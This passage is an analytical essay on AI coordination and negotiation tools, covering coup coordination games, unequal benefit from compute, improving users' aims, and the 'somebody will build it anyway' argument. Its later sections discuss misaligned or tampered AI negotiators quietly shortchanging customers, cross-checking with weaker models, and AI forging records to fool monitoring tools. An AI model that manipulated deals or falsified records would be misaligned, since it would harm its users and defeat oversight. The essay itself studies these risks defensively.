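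Information can also decide whether a coup succeeds. Hadshar cites Singh's argument that coups are basically coordination games, in which soldiers try to do what they expect other soldiers to do. Suppose an officer gains 10 by joining a successful coup and loses 30 by joining a failed one. Staying loyal costs the officer 10 if the government falls and nothing if it survives. Joining is then the better choice if the coup has more than a 60% chance of success:

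10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > −10*p*, so *p* > 0.6

If the plotters seize the television station and convince every officer that the coup has an 80% chance of succeeding, the officers join, which makes success likely. But if the officers can check for themselves that most of the army hasn't moved, they stay loyal and the coup collapses.

However, if a coup really had an 80% chance of succeeding, an accurate forecast would help it by persuading the remaining officers to join. Good information protects governments that have real support among their soldiers, whether or not those governments treat people well.

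Equal access also doesn't mean equal benefit. Forethought warns that facilitation, arbitration and negotiation could need a lot of computing power, so they might help wealthy actors most. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending improves an AI negotiator by the same amount. A landlord who spends $10,000 would then have a negotiator three improvements better than that of a tenant who spends $10. A thousand such tenants could match the landlord by pooling their money, but they would have to agree on what to ask for.

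This matters because the case for wide access depends on users gaining fairly equally. Public funding for tenants, patients or small countries could narrow the gap, though a government that pays for its critics' tools may also be able to cut off their access.

### Better aims as well as better skills

Some builders may hope to improve people's aims as well as their skills. Vaintrob favoured this for tools that anyone can use, and pointed to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argues for developing "truth-seeking self-aware altruistic decision-making".

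These qualities can make up for each other's weaknesses. People who want to help but don't check the facts may run a campaign that turns the public against farmed animals, while those who know the facts may behave like ExxonMobil if they don't care about others. Self-awareness matters because people who consider themselves altruists may not notice when they are after money or status.

Even a small improvement in its users' aims can make a tool safer. In the earlier example, slightly softer aims cancelled the harm from the cartel's better decisions.

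Drescher suggested teaching users about evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the theory that a large enough universe contains many distant beings who reason as we do, so our choice to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too. An altruist with unusual goals might then have a reason to leave room for other people's goals. But the theory is speculative. Drescher also meant the suggestion for people who are already altruistic, so it probably wouldn't do much about cartels.

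Institutions may also object to outsiders improving their values. The Effective Institutions Project asked for comments on a definition of its field that included bringing institutions closer to effective altruism. Of the 43 people who commented, a large majority disliked that part. The most common worry was that it would put off people outside the movement, and several thought such projects should serve an institution's own preferences.

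A ministry that would welcome a forecasting course may refuse one that comes with moral instruction, and the institutions with the worst aims are probably the least likely to sign up. Changing an institution's rules may work better than trying to change its staff's values. For example, a government could set up a committee to report on how its plans might endanger future generations. Ministers could ignore the reports, but they would find it harder to claim they hadn't been warned.

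### If somebody will build them anyway

Forethought thinks coordination tools will be so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them. If so, careful builders who start early may be able to influence which versions spread and how seriously people take the dangers. This is a good reason to compare a tool with the one somebody else would have built, rather than with having no such tool, but it doesn't show that building the tool sooner does good.

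Suppose a careless company would release a negotiation tool in 2030 that does 2 units of harm a year. A careful group could release a safer one in 2028 that does 1 unit a year. The early release adds 2 units of harm by 2030. If everyone then uses the safer tool instead of the careless one for ten years, that prevents 10 units of harm. But if the safer tool has only a 10% chance of becoming the standard, the expected reduction is 1 unit, less than the harm added by the early release. The early release is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%.

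A careful builder may not be able to have that much influence. Drescher considered making it difficult for users to keep their models private, which would let outsiders see what they were planning, but expected that people would run copies of the software on their own servers. A successful pioneer also shows less careful companies that there is a market, and may train some of their future staff.

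The claim that somebody will build the tools anyway is also weaker for some tools than for others. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, but thinks confidential monitoring and oversight tools may need money from governments or philanthropists. People who build tools that need such funding can't assume that somebody else would have made them, so they may do more good but are also more responsible for any harm.

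The prediction that a dangerous tool will be built anyway can be self-fulfilling. If five companies each build one only because they expect the other four to, each can truthfully say that the others would have built it anyway. But an agreement among all five could have prevented this, and better coordination tools might have helped them reach one.

### AI negotiators as a point of attack

Careful builders can also create new weaknesses. In 2026 a reader of Forethought's sketches pointed out that AI systems would be negotiating for people, settling their disputes and learning their private wishes. A misaligned or manipulated system in that position could have a lot of influence. For example, an AI negotiator that gave away $5 too much in each of 10 million deals would cost its customers $50 million in total, but no single customer would have much reason to investigate.

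One of Forethought's researchers agreed that this was a significant concern, but was more worried for now about people tampering with the systems than about AI scheming on its own. Many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than those available at the time, which might not be able to scheme effectively. Users could also run older, cheaper models alongside the main one and investigate whenever the models disagreed. This would probably catch some manipulation, but language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

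Another reader replied that weak, obedient models could be part of the problem, because a more capable misaligned AI might find them easy to work with. Digital banking gave hackers more to attack, and it is probably good that very old computers control some nuclear weapons. Similarly, running more of the economy through AI negotiators could give a hostile system more to exploit, even if each negotiator is harmless by itself.

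Monitoring tools have a related problem, since AI can produce convincing false records very easily. The researcher suggested that AI inspectors might eventually need robots with cameras, because faking a whole consistent world is much harder than faking a document. But while a camera can show how many missiles are in a warehouse, it can't show whether a government means to keep its promises or whether a clever manoeuvre breaks the spirit of a treaty.

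Honest AI negotiators may also struggle to attract users. If one side's AI has to tell the truth and the other side's human negotiator can exaggerate, the honest side may get the worse deal. The researcher replied that an AI could keep secrets without lying, and that a system used by many people could build a much longer record of honesty than any individual can. That record takes time to build, so the first users may get worse deals while later users benefit from the reputation.

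Forethought suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office. Mistakes there would do little harm, and trials could reveal misunderstandings and technical faults. But people have little reason to cheat over office temperature, so even years of success would be weak evidence that the same system could safely negotiate an arms treaty.
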